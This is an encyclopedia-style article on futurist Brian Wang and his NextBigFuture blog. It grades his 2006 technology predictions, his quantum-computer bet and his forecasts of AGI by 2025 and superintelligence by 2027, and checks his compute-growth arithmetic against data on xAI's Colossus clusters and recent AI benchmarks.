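# Brian Wang's NextBigFuture blog and its forecasts of AGI and the singularity

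## Brian Wang and the NextBigFuture blog

Brian Wang is a Canadian-American futurist and investor who writes NextBigFuture, a long-running blog on emerging technology. He has published dated forecasts since 2006, on subjects from stronger fibres to space colonies. In two of the later ones, he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2025 and undisputed superintelligence for 2027. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field.

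### Career and investments

Wang's background is in business computing. According to the biographical note under his article in the March 2006 issue of the newsletter NanoNews-Now, by Rawstern, Wang and Varga, he holds a computer science degree and an MBA from Canadian universities. By then he had worked in information technology for 20 years and had founded a consulting company with offices in Canada and the United States. A profile on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page adds e-commerce, internet startups and real estate investing. (The foundation is a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, and Wang served as its director of research.)

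Wang came to futurism through molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products atom by atom with tiny machines. In 1997 he became a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the idea, and he later helped write its 2003 relaunch plan. He then joined a task force at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied how such machines might affect economies and war, and he moderated its technology group. The task force's first members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and more than 60 people had joined by March 2006.

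In those years, Wang expected nanofactories, machines that would do this atom-by-atom building, to arrive before human-level AI. In an article that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he put the first one five to fifteen years away. He assumed that engineers would need nanofactory-level tools to reverse-engineer the human brain, and that they would need the brain's design to build the AI. Both assumptions failed, since nobody has built a nanofactory and developers made the language models of the 2020s by training large networks on text, without a map of the brain.

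According to an older version of Nextbigfuture's *About* page, Wang gave a yearly nanotechnology lecture from 2009 to 2012 at Singularity University, a Californian company that Kurzweil co-founded to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. He also worked on a ten-year plan for the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, and spent two years in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants gave probabilities for questions about world events, and the organisers scored them using resolution criteria, which are tests fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. Wang followed other people's rules in the tournament, but on his blog he chooses and words the questions and judges the results himself.

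His more recent biographies emphasize investing. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Brian Wang* page describes him as a venture investor, futurist and technology analyst. *About the speaker*, an undated conference biography, describes him as a co-founder who raises money for early-stage companies and a board member of Monte Jade West, a Silicon Valley business association with ties to Taiwan. The author note under his blog posts has also listed him as head of research for deep-technology investments at Allocations, a firm that sets up private investment funds, and as an angel investor with Space Angels, a network that backs space companies.

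This calls for disclosure, though it doesn't make his forecasts wrong. Someone who raises money for young technology companies earns part of his living from other people's belief that technology will soon advance quickly. If he forecasts that a product will create an enormous market, some readers will take that as a reason to buy the maker's shares, and he may already hold those shares. Even if he owned nothing he wrote about, the habits of venture investing would be a problem. Venture investing pays off when one bet in twenty succeeds hugely, so a good venture investor learns to ask how big something could get if everything went well, which is a poor habit for predicting the year it will happen.

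An investor could fairly argue that having money at stake is a sign of sincerity, and that a pundit with no position risks nothing by being wrong. But readers can give Wang credit for his position only if they know what it is, and a general biography doesn't tell them. They need to know, post by post, whether he holds a stake in the company under discussion or is raising money for it.

### The blog

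In 2006 Wang was writing at advancednano.blogspot.com, a nanotechnology blog where he kept the supporting notes for his first big list of predictions. As he covered more subjects, the blog became NextBigFuture.com. Its older "about" page lists his subjects as nuclear power and fusion, space, quantum computers, superconductors, military technology, AI and megacities. He now also publishes on Substack.

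Wang had written some 8,000 articles at one point and more than 16,000 by the time of that "about" page. ooh.directory, an independent catalogue of blogs that counts posts from their feeds, recorded 1,639 posts in 2023, or about four and a half a day. The monthly count peaked at 191 in January 2024 and had fallen to 83 by May. Among thousands of posts, some forecasts will prove strikingly accurate, and anyone could make the record look impressive by collecting only those. A fair score needs a list that was complete before the results came in, which is why the 156 predictions Wang published in 2006 are so useful.

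A typical post begins with somebody else's news, such as a company statement, a scientific paper or a video. Wang passes it on, often in much of the original wording, then extends the trend, and sometimes puts a year on where it leads. Three posts that ooh.directory caught in late July 2024 show the range:

- One reported that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly again after a leak. Its text begins "The SpaceX team submitted our report to the FAA", where "our" can only mean SpaceX's.
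- Another set out a plan for rebuilding the $1.5 trillion software industry with companies of 10 to 20 people and a lot of AI. The plan belongs to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whose name is in the text but not in the headline.
- In the third, Wang described his own conversation on a YouTube channel about what would follow from combining Tesla's AI with Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He expected massive changes to the world.

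The first is news, the second describes Palihapitiya's vision, and only the third contains a forecast by Wang. They look alike on the page, so a reader who skims could easily credit Wang with Palihapitiya's idea or mistake a company's timetable for Wang's independent judgement of it. The risk is greatest with Musk, because Wang covers his companies constantly and often repeats his dates.

According to NextBigFuture's current "about" page, the blog has nearly 1 million readers a month and over 4 million a year. These figures are consistent if Wang counts each person once per month for the first and once per year for the second. The monthly counts would then add up to almost 12 million a year, so the average reader would visit in about three months out of twelve, which is believable for a site that many people reach through a search or a shared link. The monthly figure could also come from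 a good month. The blog earlier claimed over a million page views a month, including feed reads. One reader can easily account for ten of those, so the earlier and current figures can't be combined to measure growth.

The conference biography goes further, ranking the blog first among science news blogs and stating that its traffic sometimes exceeds that of technologyreview.com, the site of MIT's technology magazine. Van Zandt (2017) gives a more modest outside description in *Next Big Future*, an entry on the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, updated in January 2026, that puts the blog under "medium traffic".

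That entry is better known for its verdict, a "high" rating for factual reporting. Van Zandt bases the rating on the blog's proper sourcing and on the fact that no fact-checker has caught it in a false claim. Both reasons concern statements about the present. A forecast for 2027 cannot fail a fact check in 2024, and fact-checkers seldom return three years later to see whether a blogger's prediction came true. Van Zandt acknowledges this limit, calling futurism "a questionable science" and some of the blog's projections questionable. He overstates the quality of the sourcing when he writes that all of the blog's information rests on credible journals and studies, since some of it comes from company statements and YouTube conversations. Still, the rating is reasonable for what it covers, and when Wang reports a company announcement, the company very probably made it.

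### The singularity and Kurzweil's dates

The third recurring term in Wang's writing, after AGI and superintelligence, is the technological singularity, a period of technological change so fast that life after it is hard to predict. Most people who use the term expect it to follow from AI that exceeds humans. They usually reason that a machine as good as people at every intellectual task would be as good as they are at designing AI. That machine, or many copies of it, would design a better one, which would be even better at designing AI. If each round is quicker than the last, or yields a bigger gain, progress that used to take decades would fit into years or months.

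People still use the word to mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished three meanings in a 2007 talk, "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". The talk is in the *Singularity Summit* archive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. The first school defines the singularity as the feedback loop just described. The second holds that once minds greater than ours are making the decisions, we can't predict what they will decide. The third, Kurzweil's, holds that technology improves along smooth exponential curves, so a careful person can use them to predict when future advances will arrive. These views conflict, and Wang's dated forecasts for the years after superintelligence depend on the third being right and the second being mostly wrong.

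The second school goes back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same range and called the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and most later forecasts are measured against those dates. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold long typed conversations and try to tell the machine from people.

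The second rests on arithmetic from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that imitating one human brain takes about 10^16 calculations a second, or 10^26 for ten billion people. He expected the price of computing to keep falling until, by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, enough for one machine to match all of humanity. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy a billion such machines each year. He therefore claimed that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He has kept that date, naming 2045 again on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, this time predicting that human intelligence would be multiplied many millions of times.

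The weak point is the assumption that a given number of calculations amounts to a given quantity of intelligence. The price of a calculation can be measured and extrapolated, but the curve is not evidence for that assumption.

Wang's early forecast was close to Kurzweil's. His 2006 list includes a "Singularity AI" with a billion times human intelligence, dated 2035 to 2050, which matches Kurzweil's multiple and gives a range around Kurzweil's year. Wang's later dates are much earlier, but they are hard to compare with Kurzweil's because the terms differ. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, whereas Wang leaves two between AGI and superintelligence. Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of minds that surpass ours. By that definition, the superintelligence Wang forecasts for 2027 would be the singularity, within Vinge's range and eighteen years ahead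 of Kurzweil's date.

### The Singularity Summits

Much of this argument took place in public at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded at Stanford in 2006. It ran every year through 2012 and regularly drew more than 800 people. NextBigFuture's coverage began with the 2008 meeting in San Jose, and Wang linked to an account by another attendee, the technologist David Wood.

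Wood had gone home impressed. In *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) he predicted that the arguments for a singularity would persuade wider and wider groups, until nobody could dismiss the idea as irrelevant. He added that whether a singularity would happen was a slightly different question. His first example was Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer of Intel, which was then the largest chipmaker. Rattner's presence gave the subject a respectability it had lacked. The organisers' announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), also advertised his view that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050, two decades later than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

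The 2008 programme also included a debate between Kurzweil and the science journalist John Horgan, a sceptic, and a talk by Marshall Brain on robots and unemployment, a subject Wang would later write about at length. Wang had ties to the events he reported on. Singularity University, where he lectured from 2009, became the Summit's co-producer, and Kurzweil, the Summit's most prominent speaker, had served with him on the nanotechnology task force.

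Some of the talks are directly relevant to whether forecasts like Wang's can work. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel spoke on "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which suggested 2016 as a possible date. In 2009 Béla Nagy compared methods for forecasting technological progress. He and his colleagues later tested such methods on the cost records of 62 technologies and found that simple trend lines did fairly well, which supports extrapolating the prices of products such as solar panels and transistors.

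At the last Singularity Summit, in 2012, Stuart Armstrong gave a talk called "How We're Predicting AI", based on a collection of past forecasts he had studied with Kaj Sotala. More than a third of the people who gave a date for human-level AI had put it 15 to 25 years away, whichever decade they wrote in, and experts' forecasts were much like those of non-experts.

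## The 156 predictions of 2006 and how they were graded

Wang's list, "Predictions For A Technological Future", came out in the March 2006 newsletter by Rawstern and colleagues. It ranges from new fibres and wireless broadband to asteroid mining, and nearly every entry has a year or a range of years. None has a probability, so the list doesn't show whether Wang thought a solar sail by 2010 was more likely than a probe reaching another solar system by 2040.

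Two predictions deal directly with how capable AI will become. Wang listed "AI Turing Test passed" under computing, for 2012-2017, and "Singularity AI" under nanotechnology, for 2035-2050. He gave no date for human-level AI, on which his later forecasts depend.

### How Wang chose his predictions

Wang explained his method in notes printed with the list. He looked first at where money and researchers' attention were going, and at what already worked. Then he checked the physics, asking for instance what people could do with a battery that stored five times the energy for its weight. Next he asked how big the payoff was, why somebody with resources would want it, and who would resist. He trusted a prediction more when it could come true in several ways. Faster data transmission, for example, could come from fibre, wireless, cable television or better software, so the failure of one wouldn't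 matter much.

These are sensible questions, but they mostly bear on whether something will happen, and the list is about when. For example, Wang argued that millions of people already accept the risks of cosmetic surgery and steroids, so they would want gene therapy for enhancement too, and that any country banning it would lose ground to countries that didn't. That is a decent argument that customers exist, but it gives no reason to expect gene therapy for strength, endurance and lifespan by 2014, the date on the list, and biologists didn't deliver it by then. He also called magbeam, a scheme for pushing spacecraft with a beam of plasma, a good bet because it promised high performance without enormous structures. He dated it 2008-2012, and nobody has flown one.

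### Entries that have come due

The ranges for these eleven entries have all ended.

| Entry | Wang's dates | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar sail | 2006-2010 | Japan's IKAROS probe sailed on sunlight in 2010 | Hit |
| 10-petaflop computer | 2012-2013 | Japan's K computer reached that speed in November 2011 | Slightly early |
| China second-largest economy at exchange rates | 2013-2015 | China passed Japan in 2010 | Early |
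| China largest economy by purchasing power | 2009-2012 | China passed the US in about 2014, on IMF figures | Late |
| Solar power the cheapest form of energy | 2015-2020 | By 2020 it was the cheapest new source of electricity in many sunny places | Hit, for electricity |
| Sub-orbital space tourism | 2007-2015 | Companies first flew paying customers in 2021 | Late |
| Life expectancy doubles | 2015-2025 | The world average rose by a few years, to about 73 | Miss |
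| Microsoft declares bankruptcy | 2015-2020 | Microsoft's market value passed $1 trillion in 2019 | Miss |
| Space elevator | 2018-2025 | Nobody has built one | Miss |
| Lunar bases | 2017-2021 | Nobody has built one | Miss |
| 10,000 people living on lunar bases | 2020-2025 | Nobody lives on the Moon | Miss |

Supercomputers, solar panels and the Chinese economy had all been improving at a fairly steady rate for years before 2006, and many people were working to keep them improving. Extrapolating those trends was nearly enough to make accurate predictions, as Nagy's work on technology costs suggests. Wang was even too cautious about the 10-petaflop machine and about China overtaking Japan. He later became too bold about China. According to a profile on the website World Transformed, by 2011 he had tables showing its economy passing America's between 2016 and 2018, measured at exchange rates,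 which still hasn't happened.

Ten petaflops is 10^16 operations a second, the same figure Kurzweil gave for imitating a human brain. The K computer's owners used it for scientific simulations, and it produced nothing resembling a mind. So Wang's hardware forecast was good, but it was of very little use for predicting AI.

Most of the misses required somebody to build a new kind of thing. Dozens of entries also depended on an "introductory nanofactory" that Wang expected between 2015 and 2023, and they failed when it didn't arrive. They included the 10,000 lunar residents, whom he listed under the heading "MNT opens up access to space and oceans" (MNT is molecular nanotechnology). A simple count is unfair to Wang because it records one mistake dozens of times, though it would have been just as unfair in his favour if the nanofactory had worked. The list also includes one prediction twice,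 about algae ponds that generate hydrogen.

### The Turing test

Wang didn't specify which version of the Turing test he meant, and whether he was right depends on the version. In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a contest in London in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human after five-minute typed conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed, using a 30% threshold taken from Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing had given that figure as part of a forecast about the year 2000, not as a pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

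The 2025 experiments were much better. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes, and then pick the person. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would choose the machine half the time. When told to play a particular kind of person, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23%. Goostman's 33% looks poor beside ELIZA's score, although the two contests had different judges and rules.

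Wang was right if the 2014 contest counts as passing the Turing test. The 2025 results are far more convincing, but they came eight years after his range ended, and the conversations were still much shorter than those in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.

### Wang's own reviews

Wang checked the predictions himself, which many futurists never do. In an early review, he counted 15 as true, partly true or on track. He shouldn't have included the ones on track, because they hadn't come true yet.

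Wang gave himself part credit for "US War with Syria", a prediction for 2008, because Israel had bombed a site there. That raid took place in September 2007 and did not lead to a war. He also listed the discovery of life on Mars as apparently correct pending confirmation, but scientists still haven't confirmed it.

Both entries come from a group that Wang called "Wildcards", along with anti-gravity and a comet that kills 99.9% of all life. A wildcard is usually an unlikely event worth thinking about, so Wang shouldn't be marked down because the comet never came, but he also shouldn't get credit when something vaguely like a wildcard happens. Several of the wildcards, including life on Mars ("2010+"), have a start year but no end year, so they can never be graded as failed.

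A resolution criterion would have settled most of this in advance. Suppose Wang had written in 2006 that the Syria entry would count only if American and Syrian forces fought each other for at least a week during 2008. The entry would then have been a miss, and an Israeli air raid would not have counted. For Mars, he could have required a confirmed announcement by a space agency before a given year. A sceptic can dispute the solar entry because gas heating in many places costs less than solar electricity for the same energy. If Wang had specified "electricity from new power plants in sunny countries", the entry would be a clear hit.

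His 2010 review was more candid. He conceded that he had been wrong about the wars, the jet air taxis that were supposed to serve 5,000 American regional airports by 2008, and the nanotube memory chips he had expected by 2009. These predictions were plainly worded and had early deadlines, which left little room for dispute. The 2011 profile on World Transformed still claims that "many" of his predictions for the first five years had proven accurate, without giving the number of failures.

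### How much depends on the grader

Kurzweil's predictions have received very different grades. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who co-founded Singularity University with him, repeated the figure and reported that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited as evidence and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

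The 12 predictions that Kurzweil counted as correct despite being off by a year or two can't explain a gap that size, since dropping them only lowers his score to 78%. The two sides must have disagreed about what most of the predictions meant, or about what had happened. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up" the facts to suit his curves. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year each year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year each year. According to Luu, it was actually growing by about 0.3 years each year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

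Using more graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong, whose study of AI forecasts came up at the last Singularity Summit, organised an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers. Luu objected that the volunteers could skip any predictions they liked, so their combined marks give little idea of what share came true. In the forum discussion *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, one participant agreed that the assessment had basically worked this way. Armstrong had already found that removing four assessors who left gaps didn't change the results, but the participant doubted that this answered the main objection.

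Luu didn't grade Wang, but Pesti (2006) collected forecasts from many sources in *Detailed Roadmap of the 21st Century*, arranged them by year, and added Wang's in January 2007. Pesti generously judged forecasts by the latest year in any range, but he was much stricter about loose wording. In 2011 he marked a batch of British Telecom's predictions for 2010 as failures because they were "unhelpfully vague", while admitting that one could argue many had succeeded. Wang's "Customized cells 2010-2014" would fail by that standard whatever biologists achieved, but would almost certainly pass by the standard of Wang's first review.

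Luu also found that poor forecasters rarely examine their mistakes and tend to advertise a few successes to sell their next predictions. Wang does better on the first point because he published his failures, but the profile's "many" is the kind of claim about successes that Luu distrusts.

### The bet on a quantum computer

Wang once wrote a forecast with something close to a resolution criterion. In 2006 he predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future, that by 31 December 2010 somebody would sell a quantum computer with more than 100 qubits or offer access to one as a commercial service. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit and can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. His list that year had given a range of 2010 to 2014 for 100 qubits, so the bet's deadline was the end of the first year in that range.

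For a while, the prediction looked unlikely to come true. The Long Now Foundation's *The qubits entangle*, an undated post from before the deadline, quoted a report that nobody had linked more than 12 qubits by entanglement, the quantum connection that makes them work as a unit. The post called the prediction good but "just a few years off". Then D-Wave, a Canadian company, sold a 128-qubit machine to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

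Sources disagree on the date of that sale. Johnston (2011), in *D-Wave sells its first quantum computer*, reported the company's announcement on 25 May 2011, nearly five months after the deadline. According to World Transformed, the sale took place in November 2010 for $10 million but was kept quiet until the following May, so Wang had won. The trade site ExecutiveBiz also dates the purchase to 2010. But D-Wave (2015) wrote in a press release that Lockheed became its first customer in 2011 "with the purchase of a 128-qubit D-Wave One".

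All of this would fit a contract signed in November and a machine delivered the next year. In that case Wang would win, since he required only a sale. But the seller's own date counts against him, so a strict judge would ask to see the contract.

The other dispute was over D-Wave's machine itself. Most physicists were trying to build general-purpose quantum computers, which run programs step by step through logic gates. D-Wave's machine uses a narrower method, quantum annealing. The user sets the strength of the links between qubits so that the lowest-energy arrangement represents the answer to a problem, and the machine settles towards that arrangement. Merali (2011), in *First Commercial Quantum Computer Is Sold*, reported that D-Wave had demonstrated quantum behaviour in a group of eight qubits, and that its chip contained sixteen such groups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told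 her there was an "enormous gap" between that and a 128-qubit chip that beats an ordinary computer at something interesting. He added that D-Wave hadn't shown that its qubits were entangled.

Aaronson had good reason to doubt the machine's speed. Four years later, Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015) compared a later D-Wave model with ordinary software in *Seeking Quantum Speedup through Spin Glasses* and wrote that a conclusive speedup "remains elusive". D-Wave has since claimed one, for simulating the behaviour of certain magnetic materials. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), the company's side estimated that one of the world's fastest supercomputers would need millions of years to match the machine's largest runs. Other physicists soon found better methods for ordinary computers that beat the machine's accuracy on two of the layouts and equalled it on a third. In *Challenging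 the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) matched or exceeded the precision of existing quantum hardware on problems of up to 128 spins (tiny magnets, each standing for one qubit).

None of this decides the bet, because Wang hadn't promised a fast or general-purpose computer. IEEE Spectrum's *A First for Quantum Computing* is sceptical of D-Wave throughout but accepts that the machine is "technically a quantum computer", which is enough to satisfy Wang's wording. The win, if it was one, is still less impressive than it sounds, since a reader in 2006 would probably have imagined a machine that could do something ordinary computers couldn't. The same goes for his prediction of 1,000 qubits in 2015-2020, which D-Wave met in 2015 with another annealer.

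### The Metaculus claim

Wang has also claimed to be in the top 1% of forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The organisers judge the outcomes, as in the Good Judgment Project, so a high rank would be better evidence than any self-review. The strength of that evidence depends on which ranking he means.

Until late 2023, Metaculus' main ranking used points. According to its *Scores FAQ*, users earned points for beating chance and for beating other forecasters. Points also accumulated, so they "reward predicting many questions". Someone who answered thousands of questions reasonably well could rank far above a better forecaster who answered fifty. If Wang's top 1% ranking is based on points, it shows that he was active and probably better than chance, but not that he was among the most accurate 1%.

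The newer Peer score is a fairer test of accuracy. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability a user gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the same quantity for everyone else, and multiplies by 100. If Wang says 80% and everyone else says 50%, he gets +47 when the event happens and -92 when it doesn't. But when Metaculus first ranked people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky, so the site now adds zeros to any shorter record until it reaches 40 questions.

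A high Peer ranking on Metaculus would be evidence of a different skill from the one the 2006 list required. Metaculus averages each score over the life of a question, so forecasters do well by revising their forecasts whenever news comes in. Wang wrote his list once, with dates up to 2080, and couldn't revise it.

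## The forecast of AGI in 2025 and superintelligence in 2027

Wang's 2006 list gave no date for human-level AI. In July 2024 he expected "technical" AGI about 2025 and "real deal" AGI from late 2025 through 2026, with possible delays of one to three years. He expected superintelligence by 2027.

Seven months later he relabelled the stages. In *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Wang (2025) predicted a "debatable" AGI for 2025, made up of xAI's next language model, Grok 4, and Grok's video and voice features. He expected clear AGI and debatable superintelligence in 2026, and superintelligence that nobody could reasonably dispute by 2027.

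In January 2026 a NextBigFuture post gave later dates, with AGI in 2026 or 2027 and superintelligence by about 2030. The post was about Musk's views and the dates match his, so it doesn't show that Wang pushed back his own superintelligence forecast by three years. At Davos that month, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. He repeated the second claim to The Economist in July, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the interview. Being smarter than all of humanity together is also a higher bar than being smarter than any individual, so Musk's 2030 doesn't contradict Wang's 2027.

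Musk tends to change the dates of his forecasts. In April 2024, Morris (2024) reported his earlier forecast of 2025 in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. Wang gave the same year for "technical" AGI three months later, so the two forecasts shouldn't count as independent.

Wang's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 is eight years earlier than the start of the 2035-2050 range he gave in 2006 for a "Singularity AI", although the 2006 forecast set a far higher bar. Between the two forecasts, he began basing his timeline on the number of chips instead of the arrival of nanofactories.

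### The argument from compute

Wang bases the early dates on the premises that current models have had far too little training, that more compute makes models more capable, and that xAI is adding compute faster than anyone before it.

He credits the first premise to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work. In April 2024, Karpathy commented on Llama 3, a family of models Meta had just released. Meta had trained the smallest on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 75 times the usual recommendation for a model of its size, and it was still improving. Karpathy concluded that the models people work with are undertrained by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000.

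That finding is real, but it implies smaller gains than it seems to. Meta's gains were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in text produced roughly the same improvement as the one before. A thousandfold increase would produce three such improvements, and the model wouldn't be anything like a thousand times better. Developers hadn't overlooked an easy gain, either. The rule that Meta exceeded is meant to produce the best model from a fixed amount of compute, and beyond the amount of text it recommends, developers usually do better by training a bigger model.

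The second premise is sound as a generalisation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, shows that training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models. But compute is a poor guide to when models will improve. The amount used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On Epoch's index of capabilities, ordinary language models improved by 6 points a year, but the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. These models use extra compute while they answer, so Wang could attribute part of the gain to compute. But the gain also required a new method, and nobody could have predicted from chip counts when it would be invented.

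### Three rates of growth

The third premise is where Wang's numbers come in. He divides recent history into eras, each with its own rate of growth in compute.

| Era | Wang's rate | Wang's total | What the rate gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Doubling every 2 years | 1,000 times in 20 years | 1,024 times |
| AI chips and language models | 5 times a year | 15,000 times in 6 years | 15,625 times |
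| xAI | 11-15 times every 6-9 months | 4 million to 200 million times in 6 years | 214 million to 130 trillion times |

The first two rows are correct, allowing for rounding, but the xAI row is not. Six years contain eight periods of nine months, and 11 to the eighth power is about 214 million, so even the slowest rate Wang states gives a total above the top of his range. His lower total of 4 million requires growth of only about 12.6 times a year. Perhaps he meant each step at the low end to take a year, but he didn't write that.

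Even a 4-million-fold increase is implausible. xAI's first big cluster had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and 4 million times that is the equivalent of 400 billion H100s. At the power efficiency of xAI's newest data centre, they would draw about 340 terawatts, or about 17 times humanity's current total rate of energy use. Chips will become more efficient by 2030, but nobody expects them to close that gap by then.

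Wang's rate better fits a company starting from almost nothing. The first few jumps are enormous because the company starts so small, and extending them for six years is a mistake.

### Colossus

Colossus is xAI's complex of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Wang treats it as the start of a new era, and he was right that xAI built it remarkably fast. Fortune (2024) reported that it came online over the Labor Day weekend with 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI cluster. Buntz (2025), in *Grok-5*, repeated xAI's own timetable of 122 days to install the first 100,000 chips and another 92 to double that number. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also expected xAI to overtake most of its rivals again with a second site.

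Independent counts show a slower second step. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the site at 100,000 chips on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025, 168 days later. The count then levels off at the equivalent of 276,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the second site at the equivalent of 278,000 H100s by October 2025 and 1.11 million by mid-June 2026.

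Together, the two sites grew about 14-fold between September 2024 and June 2026. That is 4.4 times a year, whereas Wang's slowest rate works out at 24 times a year. Starting the count in August 2024, when only 25,000 chips were running, raises the figure to about 9. So xAI's hardware grew at roughly the pace Wang had assigned to the era that xAI was supposed to have ended. (The comparison is loose, because the industry's 5 times a year measures the compute in training runs, which also grows when companies train for longer.)

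Wang also forecast that compute could reach 2 × 10²² FLOPS, or arithmetic operations a second, by the end of 2025. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers, because chips process shorter numbers faster. At 8-bit precision, which Epoch uses, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Wang's figure implies 10 million H100s. The two Colossus sites had the equivalent of about 554,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly an eighteenth of that.

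Wang may have been counting 4-bit operations on Nvidia's next chip, the B200. Nvidia advertised it at up to 2 × 10¹⁶ of these operations a second, so a million chips would give exactly Wang's total, and xAI had talked of expanding to a million chips. But by the end of 2025 xAI had only about 140,000 of that generation, so even on this reading the forecast was far too high.

The next step in Wang's forecast was 10²⁵ FLOPS in 2027 or 2028, from data centres with 10 million chips and two more chip upgrades. Each chip would have to be 50 times as fast as Nvidia's advertised figure for the B200, so each upgrade would have to make chips about seven times as fast. According to Epoch, the previous upgrade, from the H100 to the B200, made them about 2.5 times as fast.

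Wang chose 10²⁵ because he took it as the combined capacity of all human brains. His post starts from *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular essay that reproduces Kurzweil's chart of how much computing power $1,000 will buy. The chart shows $1,000 buying that combined capacity by about 2050. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion by June 2026, so Wang was comparing a $1,000 computer with a purchase some 36 million times larger. A data centre can reach a given speed decades before a $1,000 computer does, even if progress never accelerates. Growth in computing power per $1,000 has been slow. Urban thought an affordable computer would match one human brain by 2025, at 10¹⁶ operations a second, but $1,000 of Colossus 2, including buildings and power supply, provides about 6 × 10¹³.

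xAI's lead in chips also didn't give it the best models. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to use all of Colossus 1, and from June it was using part of Colossus 2 as well. Meanwhile xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was still training Grok 5, according to a SpaceX filing described by CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data centre, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. So Wang picked the right builder, but much of the benefit went to a competitor that rented the machines.

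### What AI could do by late 2026

The strongest evidence for Wang comes from mathematics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The world's best mathematicians had failed at both for generations, so Wang's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 would look cautious if superintelligence only had to cover mathematics.

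METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on mostly software tasks. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, it would reach about 350 hours, or nine working weeks, by the end of 2027.

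Progress on paid work has been just as quick, from a lower base. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 therefore falls short of a professional on most of the projects. Epoch AI reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

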